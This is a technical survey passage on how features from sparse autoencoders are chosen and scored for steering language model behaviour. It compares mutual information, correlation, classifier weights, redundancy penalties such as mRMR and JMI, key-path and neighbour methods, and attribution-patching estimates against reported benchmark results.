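SPARE uses mutual information to choose features that control whether a model answers from a document or from its own memory. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) give the model a question together with a document that contradicts the answer it learned in training. They label each prompt $C$ if the model gives the document's answer and $M$ if it gives the learned one. They record activations at the last token of the prompt.

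Next, they estimate each feature's mutual information with the label, using the scikit-learn function described above, and sort the features in each layer. Instead of fixing the number of features, they keep the smallest $k$ whose scores add up to a share $K$ of the layer's total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(Z_i;Y) \ge K\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(Z_i;Y)$$

They chose $K$ on development data, setting it to 7 percent for Llama-3-8B, 6 percent for Llama-2-7B and 1 percent for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma-2-9B, this kept 55 to 107 features in each of six layers, about 400 altogether. On average, a selected feature had about 20 times the score of a typical one. The total on the right-hand side includes every feature, so upward bias in 131,072 estimates can inflate it and change $k$. Subtracting the bias would correct this without changing the order of the features. The method also scores each feature separately, so it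 can keep several that carry the same information.

Because mutual information has no sign, SPARE takes the sign from the class means. A feature with a higher mean in class $C$ supports using the document, and the others support using memory. To steer towards memory, the method calculates how much to remove from each document feature and how much to add to each memory feature:

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, \bar z_{C,i}) \qquad z_i^+ = \max(\bar z_{M,i} - z_i, 0)$$

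Here $\bar z_{C,i}$ and $\bar z_{M,i}$ are averages over the two classes, weighted by the model's confidence in its answer. The edit at the last prompt token is then

$$h' = h + \alpha\Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} z_i^+ d_i - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} z_i^- d_i\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the document and memory features. To steer towards the document, the two sets exchange roles. A document feature that is inactive on a prompt has $z_i^-=0$, so the edit subtracts nothing for it. If the feature is active, an $\alpha$ of 2 can subtract up to twice its activation.

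The table shows the percentage of answers on NQSwap, a set of questions with altered documents, that exactly match the intended answer. For every model and target, the strongest alternative was putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt.

| Model and target | No steering | Examples in the prompt | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, memory | 26.6 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, document | 42.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
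| Llama-2-7B, memory | 22.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, document | 41.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, memory | 26.3 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, document | 46.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

These results depend heavily on the editing rule. Making the same edit on every prompt left accuracy close to the unsteered model's. Adding features without removing any was worse than no steering, and removing features without adding any reduced accuracy to zero for both targets. SPARE's lead over methods that steer without an SAE therefore doesn't show that mutual information is a better score than, say, the difference in means.

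SPARE also needed little data. Its performance improved as the number of examples used for scoring rose from 8 to 128, but only slightly after that. With so few examples, some of the selected features may well have scored highly by chance. If so, steering still worked, perhaps because the other features had most of the effect.

### CorrSteer

Pearson correlation is simpler to compute and includes a sign. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, correlate each feature's activation with the outcome of a task, such as whether the model answered correctly or refused a harmful request:

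$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

For two equally common outcomes, the correlation is $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$, where $d$ is Cohen's d, so $r$ and $d$ rank features identically. For an on/off feature with a weak relationship to the outcome, the mutual information $I$ is approximately $r^2/2$. Mutual information and the size of the correlation therefore rank features differently mainly when activation strength matters and is not linearly related to the outcome.

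Cho and colleagues justify correlation on the grounds that an SAE's decoder is linear, but the rest of the model is not, so activation and success need not be linearly related. A better argument is that steering with a fixed push moves a feature in only one direction. A feature like the earlier one, with activations of 0, 1 and 2, gives no reason to choose either direction. Correlation scores that feature at zero, while mutual information ranks it first.

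CorrSteer records activations on tokens that the model generates. For replies of several tokens, it takes each feature's highest activation. CorrSteer-A then keeps the most positively correlated feature in each layer and sets the coefficient to the feature's average activation on successful examples. A second version, CorrSteer-P, adds a small interventional test by steering on validation data and keeping only features that improve on the unsteered model. A feature that works only in combination with others can still fail this test.

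The table shows averages over several random seeds on Gemma-2-2B.

| Task | No steering | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Ambiguous questions about social groups (BBQ) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Pruning helped on BBQ, where it kept 7 of 25 features, and prevented most of the damage on mathematics. It lowered the average on the other two tasks, though the HarmBench results had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across seeds. HarmBench had only 108 examples, and Cho and colleagues found that selection became stable at about 4,000 examples. Their adapted version of SPARE usually scored close to CorrSteer-A on the same benchmarks.

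Choosing features by their correlation with success can select features tied to a side effect of success. On one seed, forcing the unsteered model to answer the exam questions with one of the four letters raised accuracy to 55.4 percent, almost as high as CorrSteer-A's 56.3. Much of CorrSteer-A's gain could therefore come from answering in the right format. Cho and colleagues kept 89 percent of the gain after removing the features for punctuation and other formatting, but a feature described as medical or mathematical could still make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

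The refusal task has a similar problem. If every training request is harmful, a feature for refusing any request looks as good as a feature for recognising harm. Cho and colleagues tested one steered model on safe questions that sound dangerous and found that its refusal rate had risen from 2.4 to 21.9 percent.

CorrSteer ignores negatively correlated features because subtracting them often seriously harmed performance. On a version of BBQ whose questions have clear answers, accuracy fell from 75 to 12 percent. But SPARE worked only when it removed features. One likely reason is that SPARE limits each removal according to the feature's current activation, whereas a fixed subtraction also changes prompts on which the feature is inactive.

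### SAE-SSV

Mutual information and correlation score one feature at a time. A linear classifier instead fits many features together, so each weight reflects what that feature adds to the others. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first filters the features down to a manageable number, then uses these weights to choose among them.

The filter is the F-statistic, which divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them. For two classes, it ranks features in the same order as the absolute correlation does. He and colleagues keep the top 128 features out of about 16,000 or 32,000, rescale their activations to a common spread, and train 50 classifiers on random subsets of the data. They average the weights, rank the features by absolute weight, and keep the smallest number that gives the greatest separation between the classes.

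When features are fitted jointly, one can be dropped because others already provide its information. A feature can also get a large weight because it corrects for noise in another feature, even if it has little connection with the attribute. Joint fitting cannot recover a pair of features that are informative only in combination, as in XOR, because the F-statistic filters out both before any classifier is trained, and a linear classifier couldn't use them anyway.

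He and colleagues use the classifier weights only to choose features. They start the steering vector from the difference in class means, then train it on examples to move activations towards the target class and away from the other, with penalties for unnatural text and large coefficients. This training therefore relearns each feature's sign and strength.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector turned negative film reviews into positive text 63.2 percent of the time, against 45.6 percent for difference-in-means on ordinary activations. Without training, the vector succeeded 13.7 percent of the time, barely above the unsteered model's 12.3 percent. This suggests that training matters far more than selection, but the trained and untrained vectors may also have differed in strength. The method scales the starting vector to length 1, whereas the trained vector's ten largest coefficients alone give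 it a length of more than 9.

Some of the selected features look like accidents of the data. The most important feature for sentiment is plausible, since it responds to criticism of film characters, but the top ten for truthfulness include features for dental health and fruit, probably because those subjects differed between the true and false statements. Better joint fitting would not remove such features, because they help predict the label in that dataset. Testing on new subjects could expose them. When He and colleagues applied the sentiment vector to a different set of reviews, steering raised the success rate from 20.2 to 37.8 percent, but it also raised the share of incoherent or irrelevant outputs from 16.7 to 28.7 percent.

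### Which tokens the score uses

The three methods also take their activations and labels from different sources, which could affect which features they select as much as the formula does.

| | SPARE | CorrSteer | SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Mutual information | Correlation | F-statistic, then classifier weights |
| Detects non-linear relationships | Yes | No | No |
| Sign | Added from class means | Included, but only positive features kept | Included, then relearned |
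| Fits features together | No | No | Yes, among 128 |
| Activations | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | Labelled texts |
| Label | The model's answer | Success at the task | The text's class |

SAE-SSV's labels describe texts that the model reads, and CorrSteer's activations can come after the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Both methods can therefore select features that detect an attribute without causing the model to produce it, such as a feature that activates on the words "I cannot" after a refusal has begun. SPARE records the activation before the first word of the answer, so the feature cannot be reacting to the answer, but something in the prompt could still cause both the activation and the answer.

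## Penalising redundancy among selected features

Scoring features separately, as SPARE does, can select several that overlap. A standard remedy in classical feature selection is to choose features one at a time and lower each candidate's score according to how much it overlaps with those already chosen. The best-known formula for this is mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance).

The mRMR criterion measures redundancy of information, where one feature's activation predicts another's. SAE features can also be redundant in direction, where their decoder directions are nearly parallel. Classical variables such as gene measurements have no direction, so the classical formulas ignore this overlap. It matters a great deal for steering because the edit is a sum of these directions.

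### MIFS and mRMR

Ideally, a researcher would find the set of $k$ features that together have the highest mutual information with the label. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, explained why this is impractical. There are too many possible sets, and even an efficient estimator needed millions of examples for a set of more than three or four variables. Battiti's substitute, MIFS (mutual information feature selection), uses only pairs of variables. With $S$ for the set chosen so far, it works as follows:

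1. Estimate $I(Z_i;Y)$ for every feature and move the feature with the highest value into $S$.
2. Give each remaining feature $k$ the score
$$J_{\text{MIFS}}(Z_k) = I(Z_k;Y) - \beta\sum_{j\in S} I(Z_k;Z_j)$$
3. Move the feature with the highest score into $S$, and repeat step 2 until $S$ is large enough.

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary ranking by mutual information. Battiti found values between 0.5 and 1 suitable for many tasks, but called the sum over pairs a heuristic that researchers must test on each problem.

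Peng, Long and Ding proposed mRMR in 2005. It follows the same steps but subtracts the average overlap instead of the sum:

$$J_{\text{mRMR}}(Z_k) = I(Z_k;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} I(Z_k;Z_j)$$

The difference between MIFS and mRMR becomes large as the set grows. Suppose $S$ already has 100 features and a candidate shares 0.01 nats with each of them. MIFS with $\beta=1$ subtracts 1 nat, which is more than the highest possible relevance for two balanced classes (0.69 nats), while mRMR subtracts only 0.01 nats.

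If the redundancy penalty is too large, MIFS starts choosing dead SAE features. A feature that is never active shares no information with anything, so it scores exactly zero, which beats every active feature whose penalty exceeds its relevance. The same can happen with mRMR if the average overlap is larger than the relevance. Removing dead features beforehand doesn't fully solve this, because rare features also have small overlap penalties. A feature that is active in 1 percent of texts has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and its overlap with any other feature cannot exceed that. Stopping when no candidate scores above zero also helps.

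Choosing 100 features from 131,072 takes about 13 million pairwise estimates, but the computation is manageable because the estimates all use activations the researcher has already recorded.

The earlier example of an exact duplicate illustrates the penalty. The method has already selected feature 1, which is active half the time and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. The first of three remaining candidates is an exact copy of feature 1, the second agrees with the label only 70 percent of the time but makes errors independent of feature 1's, and the third is never active. The table gives all values in nats, and its final column shows how much information about the label each candidate adds to feature 1.

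| Candidate | Relevance | Overlap with feature 1 | mRMR score | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.368 | 0.693 | −0.325 | 0 |
| Weaker feature with independent errors | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Never active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by relevance would choose the copy next, while mRMR chooses the weaker feature, the only one that improves prediction. But mRMR also ranks the copy below the dead feature, when neither improves prediction.

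### The term that mRMR leaves out

Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, derived both formulas from a single objective, which is to choose the features that let a model give the correct labels the highest probability. If the search adds one feature at a time, the best next feature is the one with the highest conditional mutual information, $I(Z_k;Y\mid S)$. This is the information about the label that the candidate adds to what $S$ already provides. A standard identity splits it into three terms:

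$$I(Z_k;Y\mid S) = I(Z_k;Y) - I(Z_k;S) + I(Z_k;S\mid Y)$$

The first two terms are relevance and redundancy. The last term is the overlap between the candidate and the selected features within each class, and it raises the score.

The terms involving the whole of $S$ are hard to estimate, so the next step replaces them with pairs. This requires an assumption: once the candidate's activation is known, the selected features are independent of one another, both overall and within each class. The score then becomes, apart from terms that are the same for every candidate,

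$$I(Z_k;Y) - \sum_{j\in S} I(Z_k;Z_j) + \sum_{j\in S} I(Z_k;Z_j\mid Y)$$

If every pair of features is also independent within each class, the last sum is zero and the criterion becomes MIFS with $\beta=1$. mRMR makes the same assumption but divides the remaining penalty by $|S|$, which amounts to assuming more strongly that the features are unrelated as the set grows. Peng, Long and Ding claimed that mRMR was equivalent to maximising the conditional mutual information, but the derivation shows that it is not.

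For the exact copy, the missing term is 0.325 nats, and adding it would raise the score from −0.325 to the correct value of zero. The omission is harmless here because a better candidate is available. It is serious when features are complementary, meaning that together they give more information about the label than the sum of what each gives alone. In the XOR example, once $Z_1$ is in the set, $Z_2$ has an mRMR score of zero because it has no relevance alone and no overlap with $Z_1$. Within each class, however, either feature determines the other, so the missing term is 0.693 nats, which is all the information about the label. A milder case might involve one feature for words of praise and another for negation. The negation feature may be a poor predictor of whether a review is positive when used alone, but it helps distinguish "good" from "not good".

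Joint mutual information (JMI), an older criterion than mRMR, includes the missing term and averages it in the same way:

$$J_{\text{JMI}}(Z_k) = I(Z_k;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\big[I(Z_k;Z_j) - I(Z_k;Z_j\mid Y)\big]$$

Brown and colleagues compared these criteria on two datasets from a feature-selection contest. GISETTE is a handwriting task with 5,000 variables. MADELON is an artificial dataset with 500 variables, designed so that variables have to be judged jointly. Both contain decoy variables that carry no information about the label. The table shows test error rates and, for MADELON, the share of selected variables that were decoys.

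| Criterion | Error on GISETTE | Error on MADELON | Decoys, MADELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information alone | 4.2% | 10.8% | 0% |
| MIFS | 42.0% | 46.1% | 92% |
| mRMR | 2.9% | 35.8% | 82% |
| JMI | 3.5% | 9.5% | 0% |

On GISETTE, the averaged penalty helped a little and the summed penalty hurt performance badly. On MADELON, mRMR did far worse than no penalty. Ordinary datasets may be more like GISETTE. Across 15 of them, JMI had the best average rank for accuracy among nine criteria (2.6), followed by mRMR (3.6). Mutual information alone averaged 5.4 and MIFS 6.5. The gap between JMI and mRMR was not statistically significant.

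These datasets had far more examples per variable than is usual for an SAE dictionary. Even with 6,000 examples on GISETTE, the exact conditional mutual information could select only 13 variables before its estimates became useless. Brown and colleagues recommend JMI in general, but suggest starting with mutual information alone when data are extremely scarce, because its selections change least from sample to sample. Having only a few hundred prompts for 131,072 features seems to be such a case.

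### Overlap in information and overlap in direction

All of this concerns prediction, where a classifier gains nothing from a second copy of a feature. In steering, a duplicate's effect depends on its decoder direction. Steering two features with coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ adds $\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2$ to the activation. If the directions are identical, this equals $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)d_1$, the same edit as steering one feature more strongly. The duplicate then takes up one of the $k$ places but does no other harm, provided the researcher tunes the overall strength afterwards.

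Two features can also carry the same information but have different directions. Suppose that in the recorded texts, one feature for apologies and another for offering alternatives are both active in every refusal and nowhere else. Either one identifies a refusal perfectly, so once one is selected, mRMR penalises the other as heavily as it would an exact copy. But pushing the first might make the model apologise, and pushing the second might make it suggest an alternative. A researcher who wanted polite and helpful refusals would need both.

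The opposite case is likely when an SAE splits a concept by context. Suppose one feature responds to praise in film reviews and another to praise in restaurant reviews, each is active in 5 percent of texts, and they are never active together. Their mutual information is only 0.003 nats, so mRMR applies almost no redundancy penalty and can easily select both. If their decoder directions are nearly parallel, steering with one is nearly the same as steering with the other.

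| | Nearly parallel directions | Very different directions |
|---|---|---|
| High mutual information | One is enough for prediction and for steering | One is enough for prediction, but they may steer differently |
| Low mutual information | Both can help prediction, but they steer almost alike | Both can help prediction, and they may steer differently |

mRMR therefore gives the wrong answer for steering in two of the four cases. A penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions would fit a fixed push better. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) It would fit less well with an editing rule like SPARE's, which removes a feature only to the extent that it is active. Under that rule, the film and restaurant features cover different prompts even if their directions are identical.

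The term that mRMR omits also matters less for steering than for prediction. That term rewards features that are informative in combination, such as praise and negation, but a fixed push cannot use the combination, since adding negation to every prompt would not make the text more positive. The term can also reward features that only correct for noise in other features. JMI's advantage over mRMR in prediction may therefore not carry over to steering.

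### Fewer features: Key Path Identification

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* uses "redundant" in another sense, for features that have little effect when steered alone. According to the paper, mutual information selects many of these features because the upstream features that activate a strong feature also activate weak ones. All of them then correlate with the model's behaviour, although only a few have much effect on it.

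The paper's method, also called Key Path Identification, tries to find those few for the task of answering from a document instead of from memory. On Gemma-2-9B it works as follows:

1. In each of layers 18 to 36, take the ten features with the highest mutual information among those that are more active when the model follows the document.
2. Push each of these 190 candidates alone on ten prompts. In its own layer and every later one, record the five features whose average activation rises most.
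3. Draw an arrow from the candidate to each recorded feature that is also a candidate. Rank the candidates by their number of incoming arrows.
4. Steer with the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 prompts. Find the layer that contains the most effective one, then keep the top-ranked features in that layer and earlier ones.

Steps 2 and 3 took about four hours on one GPU. The best layer was 28. The method kept 8 features for the Macnoise dataset and 11 for NQ-Swap, whereas SPARE used about 400 on the same model. The test prompts were ones on which the unsteered model had ignored the document, so accuracy without steering was below 3 percent. The middle columns show how often each steered model gave the document's answer on these prompts. The last two columns show accuracy on prompts without a conflict, where the unsteered models scored at least 99 percent.

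| Model and dataset | SPARE | Key paths | SPARE, no conflict | Key paths, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

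The average gain over SPARE is about ten percentage points, but more than half of it comes from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise. Without that case, the average gain is 5.6 points. The paper attributes SPARE's poor result there to its choice of layers. SPARE steered layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, while five of the eight key-path features are in layers 26 to 28.

The evidence on side effects is more consistent. On school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B scored 62.6 percent unsteered, about 61 percent with key paths and 53 to 55 percent with SPARE. The researchers also tested the same settings on a harder dataset with invented documents, which neither method had used for selection. SPARE cut the accuracy of the two Llama models from around 50 percent to between 11 and 22 percent, while key paths raised it to about 60 percent.

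These results show that a small set of features can steer better than a large one and do less damage, but not that the arrows are the reason. The methods used different layers and different edits, since SPARE adds and removes features while Key Path Identification only adds them. Key Path Identification also tested features by steering with them before the final selection. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to keep the eight candidates that individually steered best and ignore the arrows. It does report that the eight features together beat each of them alone, but adding eight features can also make a larger edit than adding one.

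In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers took the key feature in layer 28 and found the feature with the most similar decoder direction in each other layer. The matches in adjacent layers were very similar to it, and both the similarity and the steering effect tended to decline with distance from layer 28. Adding the key feature's own direction in earlier layers worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. Features from different layers can therefore be near-duplicates, and a method that selects features separately in each layer can miss this.

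### Similar features: Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection

Liu and colleagues take what looks like the opposite approach. Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), deliberately selects features whose decoder directions are similar. The aim is to recover the useful members of split groups that a top-$k$ cut misses. NIFS can be added to any score that ranks features:

1. Rank the features by the chosen score and keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
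2. Add the highest-ranked feature in the pool to the core set.
3. Find its nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine similarity, and add them to the neighbour set. The researchers choose the number of neighbours on validation data.
4. Continue down the ranking until the core and neighbour sets contain $k$ features in total.
5. Multiply the usual coefficient of each neighbour by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

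NIFS therefore changes which features are in the set, but not how many. With $k=100$ and four neighbours per core feature, the final set could contain only 20 core features and 80 neighbours, if no neighbour appears twice. None of these features can rank below 200, so "low-ranked" here means just below the usual cutoff, and features near the bottom of the dictionary cannot be selected.

Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four scores and tested it on two models and three tasks, using five random seeds. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of 1.2. The gain was significant at $p<0.1$ in 17 of them. That threshold is lenient, but if NIFS had no effect, only two or three of 24 tests would be expected to pass it. On a larger model, Gemma3-12B, 11 of 12 success rates rose, by up to 2.75 points, and one fell by 0.17. Measured fluency hardly changed.

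The gains look real but small. The largest, a rise in success rate from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, came from choosing features by mean difference to make Llama-2-7B less toxic. That result needs some caution because, in the same setting, using more features made the model produce meaningless text, which scored as a success on the toxicity measure.

Control experiments suggest that the neighbours themselves matter. On detoxification with Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the same pool, and success was 2.0 to 6.1 points lower than with NIFS. Using only the core features also did worse than NIFS, as did selecting ten times as many features by the original score.

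However, these controls don't separate the choice of features from the strength of steering. Neighbours point partly the same way as the core feature, so they strengthen the push in its direction, while random features mostly don't. If a neighbour has cosine similarity $c$ to the core feature and the same average activation, then after reweighting it adds $c^2$ times the core feature's own push in that direction. Four such neighbours with a similarity of 0.3 would increase the push by 36 percent. The paper doesn't describe any adjustment for this, so some of the gain could come from stronger steering.

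The neighbours are also less similar than their name suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that random directions in this space would almost never have a similarity above 0.24, and the averages they measured were higher. But a similarity of 0.3 still means an angle of about 73 degrees, so each neighbour pushes mostly in a new direction.

Higher similarity does not always mean a closer match in meaning. In the paper's examples for detoxification, a core feature for anger has neighbours for profanity and negative emotion, each with a similarity of about 0.2. A core feature for medical test results has a neighbour for punctuation with a similarity of 0.44. Because NIFS weights neighbours by similarity, the punctuation feature keeps a larger share of its coefficient than the profanity feature.

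### Whether the two studies conflict

Key Path Identification removes features that steer weakly alone, whereas NIFS adds features that resemble those already chosen. Their comparisons also differ, since Key Path Identification replaced hundreds of features in one set of layers with about ten in another, while NIFS exchanged features within a fixed-size set in one layer. In both studies, a feature's rank was a poor guide near the cutoff, and taking more features from the same ranking didn't help.

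Their methods may even produce similar steering vectors. Suppose ten features each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to some central direction and are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them then have a similarity of 0.25, roughly what Liu and colleagues found between neighbours. If a researcher steers with all ten at equal strength, their contributions along the central direction add up to 5, while their perpendicular parts combine to a length of only 2.7. The total has a similarity of 0.88 to the central direction, compared with 0.5 for each feature alone.

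If the dictionary already contains a feature close to the central direction, pushing that feature harder would have much the same effect as adding its neighbours. Key Path Identification may be good at finding such features, because pushing a feature tends to activate others that respond to its direction, so a feature at the centre of a group would have many incoming arrows. Adding neighbours should help more where the dictionary has split the concept so finely that no single feature is close to the centre. A strong penalty on similar directions could then make steering worse, since it would leave one off-centre feature in place of the whole group. Neither study tests this explanation. An experiment could do so by adding neighbours to the key-path features and, separately, the same number of random candidates, with the strength adjusted so that all the edits change the output equally.

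These two studies don't test mRMR either. Both start from scores for individual features, and neither subtracts the mutual information between features. A direct test would use one set of mutual information scores to select $k$ features in three ways: with no penalty, with mRMR, and with a penalty on cosine similarity. The layer, editing rule and tuning procedure would stay the same. The most informative features to examine would be those that mRMR rejects even though their directions differ from those of the selected features, because a classifier can do without them but steering may need them.

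## Ablation effects and their gradient estimates

The scores from symmetric KL to mRMR are all observational. Removing a feature and measuring how the output changes gives the simplest interventional score. A gradient calculation can estimate this change for every feature in a dictionary at once.

### Three ways to remove a feature

Run the model on a prompt $x$, and let $m(h)$ be some number calculated from its output, written as a function of the activation $h$ at the SAE's layer. The ablation effect of feature $i$ is the change in $m$ when a reference value $r_i$ replaces the feature's activation $z_i$:

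$$A_i(x) = m\big(h + (r_i - z_i)d_i\big) - m(h)$$

A negative effect means that the feature had been raising $m$. Researchers usually rank features by the absolute value.

Zero-ablation sets $r_i = 0$, mean-ablation sets it to the feature's average over a reference dataset, and patching sets it to the feature's activation on a second prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of patching from "The teachers" into "The teacher" while measuring $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. If patching one feature raises this difference sharply, the feature carries information about whether the subject is plural.

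The three edits can rank features differently. Suppose a feature for film reviews has an activation of 10 in both a positive and a negative review. Zero-ablation sets the activation to 0, which may badly damage the model's predictions. Patching the activation from one review into the other leaves it at 10, so the effect is exactly zero. Patching is therefore better at isolating an attribute such as sentiment, provided the two prompts differ in nothing else.

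*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines effects using only activations that the model produces on some prompt, which rules out both zero- and mean-ablation. For SAE features, mean-ablation is the more artificial of the two, because zero is the most common activation of nearly every feature, while the mean may be a value the feature never takes. For example, a feature with an activation of 20 on 5 percent of tokens and zero elsewhere has a mean of 1. In a JumpReLU SAE, the feature cannot take that value if its threshold is higher than 1.

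### How the measure and the prompts change the ranking

Common output measures include the probability of one token, the difference in log probability between two tokens, and the loss on the next token. Suppose the model chooses between a happy and a sad word. Ablating feature A lowers the log odds of the happy word by 1 on a prompt where its probability is 0.50, so the probability falls by 0.23. Ablating feature B lowers the log odds by 2 on a prompt where the probability is 0.98, so the probability falls by only 0.11. Log odds and probability therefore rank the two features in opposite orders.

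A difference between two tokens also leaves out anything that affects both equally. If a feature makes the model more likely to end a sentence with a judgement of any kind, ablating it might lower "wonderful" and "awful" by the same amount. The ablation would then leave the difference unchanged, even though it could make "wonderful" much less likely.

A feature's score also depends on how researchers average its effects over prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, average the absolute effects, while Marks and colleagues average the signed ones. If ablating a feature raises $m$ by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the absolute average is 1 and the signed average is 0. Steering by a fixed amount along that feature would also raise $m$ on some prompts and lower it on others, so the signed average suits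 steering better. When prompts don't share a template, Marks and colleagues also sum a feature's effects over all token positions before averaging, which favours features that are active on many tokens.

### Attribution patching

Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for each feature and prompt. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor estimate. Expanding $m$ around the unedited activation, with $\delta_i = r_i - z_i$, gives

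$$A_i = \delta_i\,(\nabla_h m \cdot d_i) + \tfrac12\,\delta_i^2\, d_i^{\top} H d_i + \dots$$

where $\nabla_h m$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Keeping only the first term gives the estimate

$$\hat A_i = (r_i - z_i)\,(\nabla_h m \cdot d_i)$$

The attribution that SCR and TPP use has nearly the same form, but with a probe's weights in place of the gradient.

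The gradient is the same for every feature in the layer, so one backward pass is enough to compute it. Multiplying it by the decoder matrix gives $\nabla_h m \cdot d_i$ for all features at once. Patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, while zero-ablation needs one of each per prompt. Estimating the effects of zero-ablating 131,072 features on 100 prompts therefore takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes instead of 13 million runs.

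Attribution patching requires a measure that has a gradient, such as the log probability of a fixed reply. It can't directly estimate the outcome that a steering benchmark measures, which is the grade a second language model gives to freshly sampled text. That grade has no gradient because sampling picks discrete tokens.

### Integrated gradients

A first-order estimate fails when the output has saturated, so that small changes in the activation barely affect it. Suppose the probability of a happy word is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the feature's activation, and $z$ is 6 on the prompt. Setting $z$ to zero lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient estimate is only −0.015. Including the second-order term brings it to −0.059, still far too small.

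Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the reference value and the actual activation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{IG}} = (r_i - z_i)\,\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_h m(h_k)\cdot d_i$$

At $h_k$, the feature's activation is $r_i + \frac{k}{N}(z_i - r_i)$. With ten points, the estimate in the example is −0.57, close to the true value of −0.50. If only one feature changes, the estimate approaches the exact ablation effect as $N$ grows, because the integral of a derivative is the total change. Marks and colleagues use ten points. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also uses ten, and always takes zero as the reference.

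Moving each feature separately would be as slow as ablation, so the usual shortcut moves all the features in a layer together. The result then no longer estimates the effect of removing one feature. For example, suppose two features are exact substitutes, each with an activation of 1, and the output is their sum capped at 1. Ablating either one changes nothing, and the gradient at their original activations is zero for both. When both move up from zero together, the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so integrated gradients gives each an effect of −0.5. This is arguably more useful for finding features to steer, since ablating one feature at a time would lead us to discard both.

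### How accurate the estimates are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the second-order term, and show that this term depends on the whole network after the edit, not just on the curve of the edited unit. Adding the term to the estimate takes one more backward pass and usually reduces the error. On one task in Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent.

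Even moderate errors in gradient estimates can change which units a researcher selects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

For SAE features, the estimates were much better. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, and the estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.9999 and 0.9996. A linear estimate probably works so well because one feature usually contributes only a small part of the activation. Marks and colleagues also found good agreement in Pythia-70M, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where attribution patching underestimated the effects and integrated gradients helped considerably. Both results are for single features in small models, and adding up the estimates for 100 features would leave out their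 interactions.

Different gradient methods can also disagree sharply. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored attention heads and MLP layers with a form of integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a backward signal that conserves the total attribution between layers. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36. For the same task, the top-ranked components under the two methods had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The top-ranked components under integrated gradients overlapped more than that even between two different tasks, at 0.56.

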